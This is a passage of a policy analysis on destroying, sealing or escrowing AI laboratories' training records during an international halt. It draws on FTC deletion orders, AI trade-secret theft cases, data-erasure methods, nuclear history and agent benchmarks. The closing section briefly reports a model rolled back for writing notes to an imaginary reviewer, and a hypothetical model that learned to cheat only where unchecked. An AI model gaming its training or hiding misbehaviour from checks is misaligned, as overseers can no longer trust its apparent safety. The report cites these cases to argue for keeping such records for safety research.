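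Each company certified its own deletion to the FTC in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the WW clause, which is almost identical to Everalbum's. None of the three deletion clauses required an outside check. The FTC can demand documents from Everalbum at ten days' notice and interview any employee who agrees to talk, but it would need some reason to doubt the sworn statement before making the effort.

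The FTC's *Decision and Order* on Rite Aid requires an independent assessor to examine the company's information-security programme every two years for 20 years. The assessor may not rely mainly on what managers assert. But the assessor reviews only the security programme, and the FTC relies on Rite Aid's sworn statement that the deletion took place. An AI agreement could have an assessor with the same powers check deletion too.

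Rite Aid also had 60 days to identify every third party that had received the images or anything derived from them, tell each one to delete the material, demand written confirmation and forward the replies to the FTC. This would work only for recipients Rite Aid knew about. The order also exempted government bodies, which are the recipients other states would worry about most in an AI halt.

These orders also left the companies able to train again. Everalbum had to delete models and algorithms "developed in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information. That definition doesn't mention experiment logs, runbooks or notes on failed runs, so the company could presumably keep those and train a new model on photos it had permission to use. It is less clear whether its training code counted as an "algorithm". The FTC meant its wording to cover the product of a training run, so an order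 to destroy a frontier laboratory's training record would have to name each kind of file.

The FTC required similar deletions from Amazon's doorbell company Ring in 2023 and from the software firm Avast in 2024, but has since become more reluctant. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said such remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that ordered no deletion. OkCupid had given about 3 million user photos to Clarifai, an AI company, in 2014.

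Clarifai deleted the OKCupid photos anyway and certified this to the FTC on 7 April 2026. Nine days later it told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It didn't answer questions about how many models there had been or how long it had used them. It had held the photos for twelve years, so deleting them could not undo whatever its engineers had learned in that time.

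### What one employee can carry away

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The files described how Google's data centres train and run large AI models, including the design of the company's chips, the software that lets chips communicate, and the software that coordinates thousands of them as one supercomputer, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

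Estimates of how much he took grew as the case went on. The first indictment, in March 2024, alleged more than 500 files, and the second, in February 2025, alleged more than 1,000 (Department of Justice). At trial, prosecutors presented evidence of more than 2,000 pages. Even with Google's network logs and a criminal investigation, the authorities needed time to establish what one man had copied.

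According to the first indictment, he avoided notice by pasting text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. Google became suspicious only in December 2023, when it detected him uploading more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement saying he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything confidential.

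He hadn't mentioned the earlier uploads. Less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files from the cloud account to his own computer. By the indictment's dates, he had already signed the statement promising deletion. Google discovered the full extent of the copying about nineteen months after the first upload, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI company. A signed promise of deletion is also all the FTC obtained from Everalbum.

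Linwei Ding's company told investors in one document that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). A jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August the judge set aside the seven espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The trade-secret counts carried up to ten years each. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*).

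Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions can make it harder for those companies to do business, but they don't retrieve files.

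Penalties of this size would probably deter few people who thought a government would reward them for a frontier laboratory's training record. Someone may also have taken a copy without a government's encouragement, because many people have access. If, for illustration, 500 employees could read the record and each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of having taken a copy home, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent.

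Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. It alleged that he had copied confidential files to a personal system shortly before resigning to join OpenAI, and had tried to hide this by renaming files and deleting logs. xAI said that it discovered the copying within weeks by reviewing records from its security software, and that Li then admitted taking files.

In September 2025, federal judge Rita Lin temporarily ordered Li to surrender his devices and give access to his accounts. She also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that its information was gone. This arrangement is stronger than the FTC's because xAI, which wanted the files deleted, could check the deletion before Li started the work. But the searchers could examine only the devices and accounts they knew about.

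A return order is also hard to enforce once files may have moved to another organisation. xAI sued OpenAI itself that month, accusing it of recruiting staff to obtain secrets. Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it didn't show wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to refile. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, had similar difficulty after accusing an engineer of downloading 14,000 files before he joined Uber. A judge ordered Uber to get the files back in 2017, but Uber said it couldn't find them on its systems, and the engineer invoked his right to silence. Waymo had learned of the suspected theft partly by luck, when a supplier copied it into an email showing an Uber circuit board.

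### What anyone can prove about erasure

Deleting a file normally removes only the computer's pointer to it, and the data stay on the disk until something overwrites them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its guidance on erasing storage devices in September 2025. It distinguishes three levels:

- *Clear* uses ordinary commands, such as overwriting, and defeats simple attempts at recovery.
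- *Purge* makes recovery infeasible even with advanced laboratory techniques, but may leave the device usable.
- *Destroy* does the same and also ruins the device, for instance by shredding or melting it.

Overwriting works less well on solid-state drives, which spread data across many memory cells and keep spare ones that users can't reach. In 2011 researchers at the University of California, San Diego tried to overwrite single files on such drives and found that between 4 and 75 per cent of the contents survived. One drive indicated that it had completed a full erase, but all its data were still there. Inspectors would therefore want to test a sample of drives themselves, or watch a machine shred the drives.

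NIST's guidance also recommends completing a certificate for each erasure, with details such as the device's serial number, the method and the person responsible. Like the certificates for chips in the MIRI draft, these would cover only the devices on an inventory.

Destroying an encryption key is much quicker. If a laboratory has encrypted its entire archive, erasing a 32-byte key makes petabytes of data unreadable at once, including backups in other countries. NIST accepts this as a way to purge a device, but the data must have been encrypted before being stored on it, and every copy of the key must be destroyed. Training records would often fail these conditions. Most engineers' notes and code have existed in readable form on a laptop, and destroying the key to the official archive would leave those versions untouched.

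Destroying the keys works much better for a record already in escrow. If opening the archive takes any three of five key shares, destroying three leaves too few to open it, and nobody has to collect the encrypted copies. States could therefore start with escrow and switch to destruction later without moving any files. They would still have to trust that the three holders had not copied their shares. A tamper-resistant device that generates the key and never exports it would avoid this problem, because inspectors could watch it being shredded. But if the device broke, the parties would lose a record they meant to keep.

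Cryptographers have also designed proofs that a device has erased its memory. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik published one in 2010 for small embedded devices. The inspector sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold, and the device must return a hash of them all, computed with a key that arrives last. The device can't start hashing until it has the key, so it has to store the bits, which overwrites whatever was there before.

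If a device with n bits of memory secretly keeps s bits of old data, it has room for only n − s of the random bits and must guess the other s, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ˢ. A device hiding even 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, would have less than one chance in 10³⁰ of guessing them all correctly.

The proof assumes that the inspector knows exactly how much memory the device has and that the device can't communicate with anything else during the test. A machine in a data centre could copy the old files to another machine and retrieve them afterwards, so the inspector would have to isolate all the storage at a site and fill it together. Filling a hypothetical laboratory's 100 petabytes with random data over a link of 100 gigabits a second would take about three months. In later versions of the proof, the inspector sends much less data, and the device generates the data that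 fills its memory through a calculation that needs all of that memory.

These methods can reveal a lot about a known device, but they cannot show whether copies exist elsewhere, which is the completeness problem again. They would be more useful for checking that a laboratory had erased its originals after placing copies in escrow, because inspectors would then have a list of the files and the systems that stored them, and could confirm that each system was empty.

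### Duties to keep records

Several laws instead require records to be kept. The EU's AI Act obliges companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the training process, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the data and the computation used. This overlaps with the configurations and data recipe in a training record, but a company could satisfy the Act with a description, while a rival engineer would want the files themselves.

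| Source of the duty | What the company must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Earlier versions of its model documentation | Until ten years after the model's release in the EU |
| California's frontier AI law | Unredacted text behind redactions in its published safety documents | Five years |
| American litigation | Anything relevant to a case it is in or can foresee | Until the duty to preserve evidence ends |
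| FTC orders | Records needed to show compliance | Five years for each record |

The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Meta declined to sign it, but the Act still binds Meta. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can also request access to it, including its source code. A laboratory that had destroyed its code could comply with the documentation rules and still be unable to meet that request.

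California's law, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish but must keep the unredacted text. None of this requires a company to preserve its runbooks. But a postmortem on a dangerous training run might be the best evidence of what happened in a reportable incident, and a company that destroyed it would find its report hard to defend.

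Lawsuits create the broadest duty to keep records. An American company that expects to be sued must stop routine deletion of anything relevant, which is called a litigation hold. If electronic evidence is permanently lost because the company didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, a court can order measures to repair the harm. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to the company, or decide the case against it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

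In May 2025, a judge hearing copyright claims by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments and might conflict with privacy law. It had to keep saving new logs until 26 September. The order covered users' chats, but plaintiffs in copyright cases also want to know which texts a company trained on, and its data recipe and experiment logs contain that information.

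In its $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which a judge provisionally approved in September 2025, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, except where it had a legal obligation to preserve them. The Everalbum order has a similar exception. The company could keep material that a court, a law or a pending case required, but had to describe it to the FTC and name the specific duty in each instance. Once that duty ended, the company had 30 days to delete the material and swear that it had done so.

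### What a destruction clause would have to override

An AI agreement could copy Everalbum's exception, but it would be a large loophole at a frontier laboratory. The leading American developers face copyright suits that can last for years, and their lawyers could argue that most experiment logs were relevant to at least one of them. Some legal holds might outlast a five-year halt. The agreement could close much of the loophole by moving any file under a hold into escrow, with access for the court and both sides' lawyers. This would preserve the evidence while preventing the laboratory from using the file.

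Without such an exception, a destruction clause would have to override the duty to preserve evidence. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that courts must enforce a treaty as domestic law only if it is written to take effect directly or Congress passes a statute to implement it. A treaty or statute of this kind would also displace California's rules. A joint declaration by two presidents would not override the duty or displace those rules, so a company that relied on one to destroy evidence would be taking a serious risk.

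The government might also have to pay compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property under the constitutional rule that the government must compensate owners when it takes their property. A laboratory ordered to destroy its methods could therefore seek compensation, and those methods may have cost billions of dollars to develop. Sealing or escrow would weaken the claim because the laboratory would expect to get its record back, although a court might treat a halt lasting decades much like destruction.

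An international agreement that the EU has joined takes precedence over ordinary EU legislation, but one between only the United States and China would not. American laboratories with models on the European market would still have to give the AI Office their documentation, so the EU would have to join the agreement or amend its law. The simplest solution might be to exempt that documentation from destruction and have the AI Office keep it under stricter security, since it reveals less about how to run the training code than the code itself does.

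Criminal defendants and people harmed by AI systems would lose evidence too, as the magistrate in the Swiss case did. Drafters could reduce the damage by giving courts and regulators a fixed period, perhaps six months, to claim files before destruction began. National legislation would need to be in force before that period ended, or a laboratory could lose a lawsuit for obeying the agreement.

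## How much delay the loss of the records would cause

Governments could have to override evidence laws and compensate laboratories if they ordered training records destroyed, so destruction would be worth doing only if it slowed a violator considerably. No laboratory is known to have lost its training record and then repeated a frontier run, so nobody has measured the delay directly. Estimates must rely on nuclear history and on tests in which AI agents rebuild training software.

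### What weapons designers could not learn from documents

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that states could partly uninvent the bomb. If states stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers trained no successors, anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent much of the work, even with the old plans. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge, which is whatever people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy in documents or computer files. A training record contains explicit knowledge but leaves out tacit knowledge.

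The study's first evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that designing a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, according to the reprint of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). Tasks that had looked like routine engineering, such as making the gun for a gun-type bomb, took long development.

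MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper summary of the research, reports that the designers insisted their simulation programs could not replace human judgement. Dennis estimates in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 people at that level.

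The third kind of evidence comes from attempts to copy a bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore. Its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed.

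Neither case isolates the effect of missing skills. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry, so the supply of plutonium may have determined how long the project took, however good the documents were. The Livermore designers were trying new designs and materials, which might have failed even if the designers had been experienced.

The main counterargument to MacKenzie and Spinardi also comes from Livermore. In the Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s, the laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources (Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*). Within about three years, they had a design the laboratory considered credible. But they did not have to build it, and much of the skill MacKenzie and Spinardi describe is in building weapons.

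MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to exaggerate their case. People in later programmes know roughly how hard the task is, can hire staff with related skills from civilian industry, and may find a simpler route to a crude weapon. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will make a programme fail more often, cost more and take longer, but probably won't stop it.

All these programmes had documents or public literature but lacked experienced people. Destroying training records at the start of a halt would instead leave experienced people without their documents. Postwar Britain is a closer parallel, because several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb before Congress cut off cooperation in 1946. Britain then took longer than the original project had, and its bomb differed significantly from the one it was trying to copy. But Britain also had to produce its own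 plutonium, so it is hard to say how much of the extra time was due to the missing papers.

The nuclear evidence therefore suggests that a training record is less useful to a thief than it might appear, and that a laboratory that kept its engineers could recover much of a lost record. Both effects would change as the halt went on and engineers went without practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that weapons-design skills might vanish after about two generations without practice, and the time the United States needed to prepare a nuclear test grew from days to years while the old data was still largely intact. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside the dismantling of its materials and institutions.

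Tacit knowledge can also move into equipment. Dennis gives the example of a method for copying DNA that at first worked only in laboratories with a technician who had "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Meta made a similar change when it automated most of the recoveries its engineers had once done by hand. If software now does this work, younger engineers may never have learned to do it themselves, so deleting the code could delay a laboratory more than its staff expect.

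### What a small cluster could recover

Engineers who had lost their notes would need to run experiments to recover the findings. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in pretraining two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much computation the experiments in each innovation's original paper used. About half of the innovations would have been possible on eight H100 chips, or with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The MIRI draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside declared facilities, so a violator could do a lot of this work on hardware that inspectors do not monitor.

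A small cluster is much less useful for work on the code that coordinates thousands of chips. Nine of the 36 innovations were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. They needed only short trials, so they used almost no computation, but testing them at scale took a lot of hardware. One was ZeRO, which spreads the data structures used in training a model across many chips. Its developers used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

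Barnett's figures probably understate how much compute the research used. He counted only the experiments that the successful papers reported, and few of those papers tested their idea on a large model. He had no data on closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount needed roughly doubled every year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s.

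On the other hand, rediscovering a method should take less work than inventing it, because an engineer who remembers that a technique worked can skip most of the failures that led to it. The 36 innovations are all published, so nobody would have to rediscover them, and Barnett's results matter here only as a guide to the secret methods in a laboratory's files.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that some of those secrets would be hard to recover on a small cluster. It compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. A researcher with only a few chips would have seen that the transformer had an advantage, but not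 how large that advantage would become with more computation.

When they extrapolated these results to the largest models of 2023, two changes accounted for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the switch to the transformer and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. Both improve efficiency more at larger scale. The exact share is uncertain because the models in the experiments had at most 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model.

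Both changes are also public knowledge. A laboratory's private record adds results on newer methods, including which ones still helped at full scale. Scher cites reports from practitioners that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. A violator on a hidden cluster could list promising methods fairly quickly, but would need a large cluster or the old record to find out which ones work at full scale.

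The records also show which methods work together. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements, the total gain was a factor of 7.9, not the 21.7 they would have got by multiplying the separate gains. An engineer who remembered every technique could still badly misjudge the combination, but an old configuration file would show which combination was used.

This advantage might shrink during a long halt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that recent methods may favour large models because developers were expanding their computing power and looked for methods that used it. Barnett expects strict limits on computing would push researchers towards methods suited to smaller systems. If illicit researchers made that shift, the old record would become less useful to them and limits on large clusters would become less effective.

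It is unclear how far private methods are ahead of public ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a frontier company may keep its advances in algorithms and data from spreading, but does not estimate how large they are. Scher guesses that the open-source community is several months behind the frontier, which gives a rough idea of how much of a lead the secrets provide. But part of that lag comes from having fewer chips, so a well-equipped laboratory that had lost its files might catch up sooner.

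### AI agents that rebuild training code

AI agents could do some of this work for a violator's engineers. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could build the software used to develop AI models. They gave 11 agents six tasks, minimal starting code and no internet access, then compared the results with established human-built systems on the same hardware.

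The best agent was Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 using Claude Code, a program that lets it write and run software. It beat the human-built system on five tasks and very nearly matched it on the sixth.

| Task | Measure | Opus 5.5 | Human-built system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain a language model from scratch | Perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better) | 12.77 | 14.17 |
| Prepare a model for reinforcement learning | Accuracy afterwards | 0.319 | 0.175 |
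| Build reinforcement learning for a coding agent | Share of tasks solved | 0.533 | 0.539 |
| Serve a model with 320 billion weights | Simulated income per chip-hour | $11.52 | $8.18 |
| Build the program through which a coding agent works | Average task score | 0.468 | 0.438 |
| Manage 28 models on a cluster | Requests served on time and completed | 0.510 | 0.460 |

Opus 5.5 had 12 hours for each of the first four tasks and less for the other two. Using the model cost $425 in total, not counting the cost of the chips. The human baselines in this test were serious engineering projects. If a violator could use a model in the same way, losing the basic training code would delay the violator by days.

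But the training tasks used only four chips, and the language models that the best agents pretrained from scratch had fewer than 1.5 billion weights. Frontier training runs last for months on tens of thousands of chips and fail in ways that cannot show up in a 12-hour run on one machine. The test therefore provides little evidence about the most valuable part of the training record. The other ten agents also did much worse, averaging 0.60 on an index where the human-built systems score 1.

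In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce the main result of each of 100 machine-learning papers from a 2025 conference, and found that the agents depended heavily on existing code.

| What the papers' authors had released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 15% |

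Each group contained different papers, so harder papers may explain some of the decline. Still, 58 of the 73 successful attempts across all groups ran the authors' own code. The most common mistake was to rewrite a method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Agents that successfully rebuilt a method made that check before using much computing time. A laboratory that deleted its code but kept its loss curves would therefore leave a violator a useful way to test replacement code.

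Salunkhe and colleagues did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini, because of the cost, so their agents were probably weaker than the best a violator could use. They also mention an earlier project in which people reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64 per cent) without the original code. That project covered a different set of papers, but the figure suggests that skilled engineers can often reproduce results without the code.

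The two studies also set different goals. Salunkhe and colleagues required agents to match a particular published result, while Zhou and colleagues let them build whatever worked best. A violator would have the same freedom as Zhou's agents, since it would want a powerful model and wouldn't care whether its new code behaved like the old code. A laboratory trying to show inspectors that it had faithfully rebuilt an old, approved method would, like Salunkhe's agents, have to match a specific target, so it would need its records more.

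Most drafts of a halt would leave such agents available. The MIRI draft lets companies keep running existing models, so models that can write training code today could presumably still do so on the first day of the halt. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. His catalogue includes monitoring what customers ask a company's models to do. A company could do this, but it would not stop a government that controlled the company, or anyone with a copy of a model whose weights are already public. The best open-weight model in the Singularity-Bench tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 0.697 and cost $4.36 to run through all six tasks.

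A violator trying to recover the lost knowledge would also create new records. Scher notes that researchers usually write down their ideas and experiments because research is difficult, and that search warrants can uncover these notes. Destroying the old records could therefore give inspectors new evidence to find, if recovery took long enough and they knew where to look.

### The breakout arithmetic

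The effect of losing a training record depends on what else the violator is waiting for. Let C be the time it needs to gather chips, R the time to recover a working training method and T the time to train the model. If it can gather chips and recover the method at the same time, its breakout time B is

B = max(C, R) + T

Suppose that training takes four months, and that a violator needs one month to get the method working again if it has its old record and nine months if it doesn't. Suppose also that the violator can have its own chips ready in half a month in an open breakout, but needs a year to gather enough chips in a covert one. All these figures are invented, as is the assumption in the table that AI agents halve the nine months.

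| | Open breakout | Covert breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Record available | 1 + 4 = 5 months | 12 + 4 = 16 months |
| Record lost | 9 + 4 = 13 months | 12 + 4 = 16 months |
| Record lost, with AI help | 4.5 + 4 = 8.5 months | 12 + 4 = 16 months |

Losing the record delays the open violator by eight months, or by three and a half if AI agents help. It does not delay the covert violator, whose engineers can finish recovering the method before the chips arrive. If gathering chips took only six months, losing the record would lengthen the breakout from 10 months to 13. Tight control of chips therefore makes destroying records less useful.

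The model is too simple because some of the recovery needs the full cluster, as the results on large-scale methods suggest, and that work cannot begin until the chips are in place. Suppose that three of the nine months need the cluster. The open breakout still takes 13 months, with six months of small experiments, three on the large cluster and four of training. The covert breakout now takes 12 + 3 + 4 = 19 months, so losing the record delays the covert violator by three months after all. If AI help halved the time needed on the large cluster too, the delay would be a month and a half.

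Training itself might also take longer, because engineers without runbooks would lose more time to failures. A run that needs 3.6 months of useful work from its machines takes four months if they do useful work 90 per cent of the time. At 55 per cent, about the rate estimated for Meta's OPT-175B, it takes six and a half months. This delay would affect open and covert violators equally, and AI agents could reduce it only if they had learned to handle failures on large clusters.

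The nine-month figure matters more than any other in the model, but there is little evidence for it. The OPT team lost about a month to false starts on a much smaller language model. If public methods are only several months behind the frontier, nine months seems rather long for a laboratory that has kept its engineers, at least early in a halt. It could be too short after twenty years, when most of those engineers would have left.

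### What a hidden copy would be worth

If both sides destroy their records and one later breaks out openly, each needs 13 months to finish. If the violator has secretly kept a copy, it needs five months and finishes eight months ahead of a rival that starts on the same day. In practice, the rival would start only after discovering the violation, so the lead would be longer. If the rival had AI help, the eight-month lead would shrink to three and a half months.

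Even a state that had not planned to keep a copy of the records might later get one by asking its engineers for files they had taken home.

Sealing and escrow change the comparison because the honest side can get its record back. The next table assumes custodians take a month to return a record and engineers need another month to get it working. It again counts time from the day each side starts.

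| What happens | Violator | Honest side | Violator's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records sealed, and both sides open their own | 5 months | 5 months | None |
| Records destroyed, but the violator kept a copy | 5 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| Records in escrow, but the violator kept a copy | 5 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| The same, but custodians cannot agree on a release | 5 months | 13 months | 8 months |
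| Records in escrow, no hidden copy | 13 months | 6 months | Honest side leads by 7 months |
| The violator seizes the only archive and can read it | 5 months | 13 months | 8 months |

Sealing does not slow a side that openly violates the agreement, but it doesn't put the honest side at a disadvantage. Escrow can slow the violator as much as destruction does while still letting the honest side respond, but only if the custodians refuse the violator's request for records and quickly grant the honest side's.

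Seizure would give the violator the same eight-month lead as a hidden copy, without the need to plan years ahead. The violator could take the archive by force if the archive was on its territory and the files were readable. Encryption, divided keys and copies in several countries would turn this case back into the one above it in the table. A violator that also obtained enough key shares would again need about five months, but the honest side could use another copy and would be only about a month behind.

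Suppose there is a 50% chance that the violator has a hidden copy and a 20% chance that custodians fail to return the honest side's record. If records are destroyed, the honest side's expected disadvantage from hidden copies is 0.5 × 8 = 4 months. If they are escrowed, it is 0.5 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8) = 1.2 months. Escrow would do worse if the violator controlled the custodians, because they would then be much more likely to fail in the cases where the honest side needed its record.

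### Restarting with permission

A laboratory with permission to resume would need about as long as an open violator, since its chips would also be ready or nearly so. With the invented figures, its first model would take five months with the record and 13 months without it. If the record were in escrow and the custodians returned it before the restart date, engineers could repair the code while they waited, which would cut the five months to about four and a half.

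If every laboratory had destroyed its records, the extra eight months would mostly mean more spending and delayed benefits. But a laboratory that had hidden a copy could finish eight months before its honest competitors without training a prohibited model. Inspectors might find such a quick restart suspicious, but the laboratory could say that AI agents had helped it rebuild its code, which would be hard to disprove.

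The delay also affects safety, in ways that depend on which part of the training record is lost. Nobody has tested the judgements in this table, which are based on the evidence above and on how the records are used.

| Part of the record | Effect of its loss on a violator | Effect of its loss on an authorised restart |
|---|---|---|
| Code for running thousands of chips | Probably the longest delay | The same delay |
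| Configurations and large-scale experiments | More trial runs on a large cluster | The same, with less basis for predicting what a new model can do |
| Reports on machine failures and loss spikes | More interruptions in training | The same |
| Reports on misbehaving models | Little delay if it accepts the risk | Engineers may repeat the training that caused the misbehaviour |
| Lists of faulty training tasks | Some wasted training | Engineers must find the faults again |

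A good postmortem on a misbehaving model records what the model did, how engineers noticed, when in training the behavior began and which remedies failed. Anthropic relied on such knowledge in February 2026, when it rolled back the model that wrote notes to an imaginary reviewer. A laboratory that restarted without a report of that episode might reward honesty in a similar way and get a similar result, which it would notice only if somebody thought to check again.

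Failed remedies may be the most important part of the records. Suppose engineers penalised a model for cheating, and later found that it had only learned to cheat where they weren't checking. Without a report of this, a new team might try the same penalty, see no more cheating and conclude that the model was safe. This kind of failure can be much harder to notice than an interrupted training run.

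Destroying reports of models cheating on their training tasks would hardly delay a reckless violator, who has little use for them. A more careful violator would benefit somewhat from having the reports, because a model that cheats on its training tasks also learns less from those tasks.

Researchers would also need those reports during the halt. Progress in safety research is one of the proposed conditions for ending the halt, and real cases of misbehaviour are some of the best material for that research, especially while nobody may train new frontier models that could produce more cases. If laboratories destroyed the reports, or sealed them along with the training code, researchers would have less to work with and the halt could last longer.
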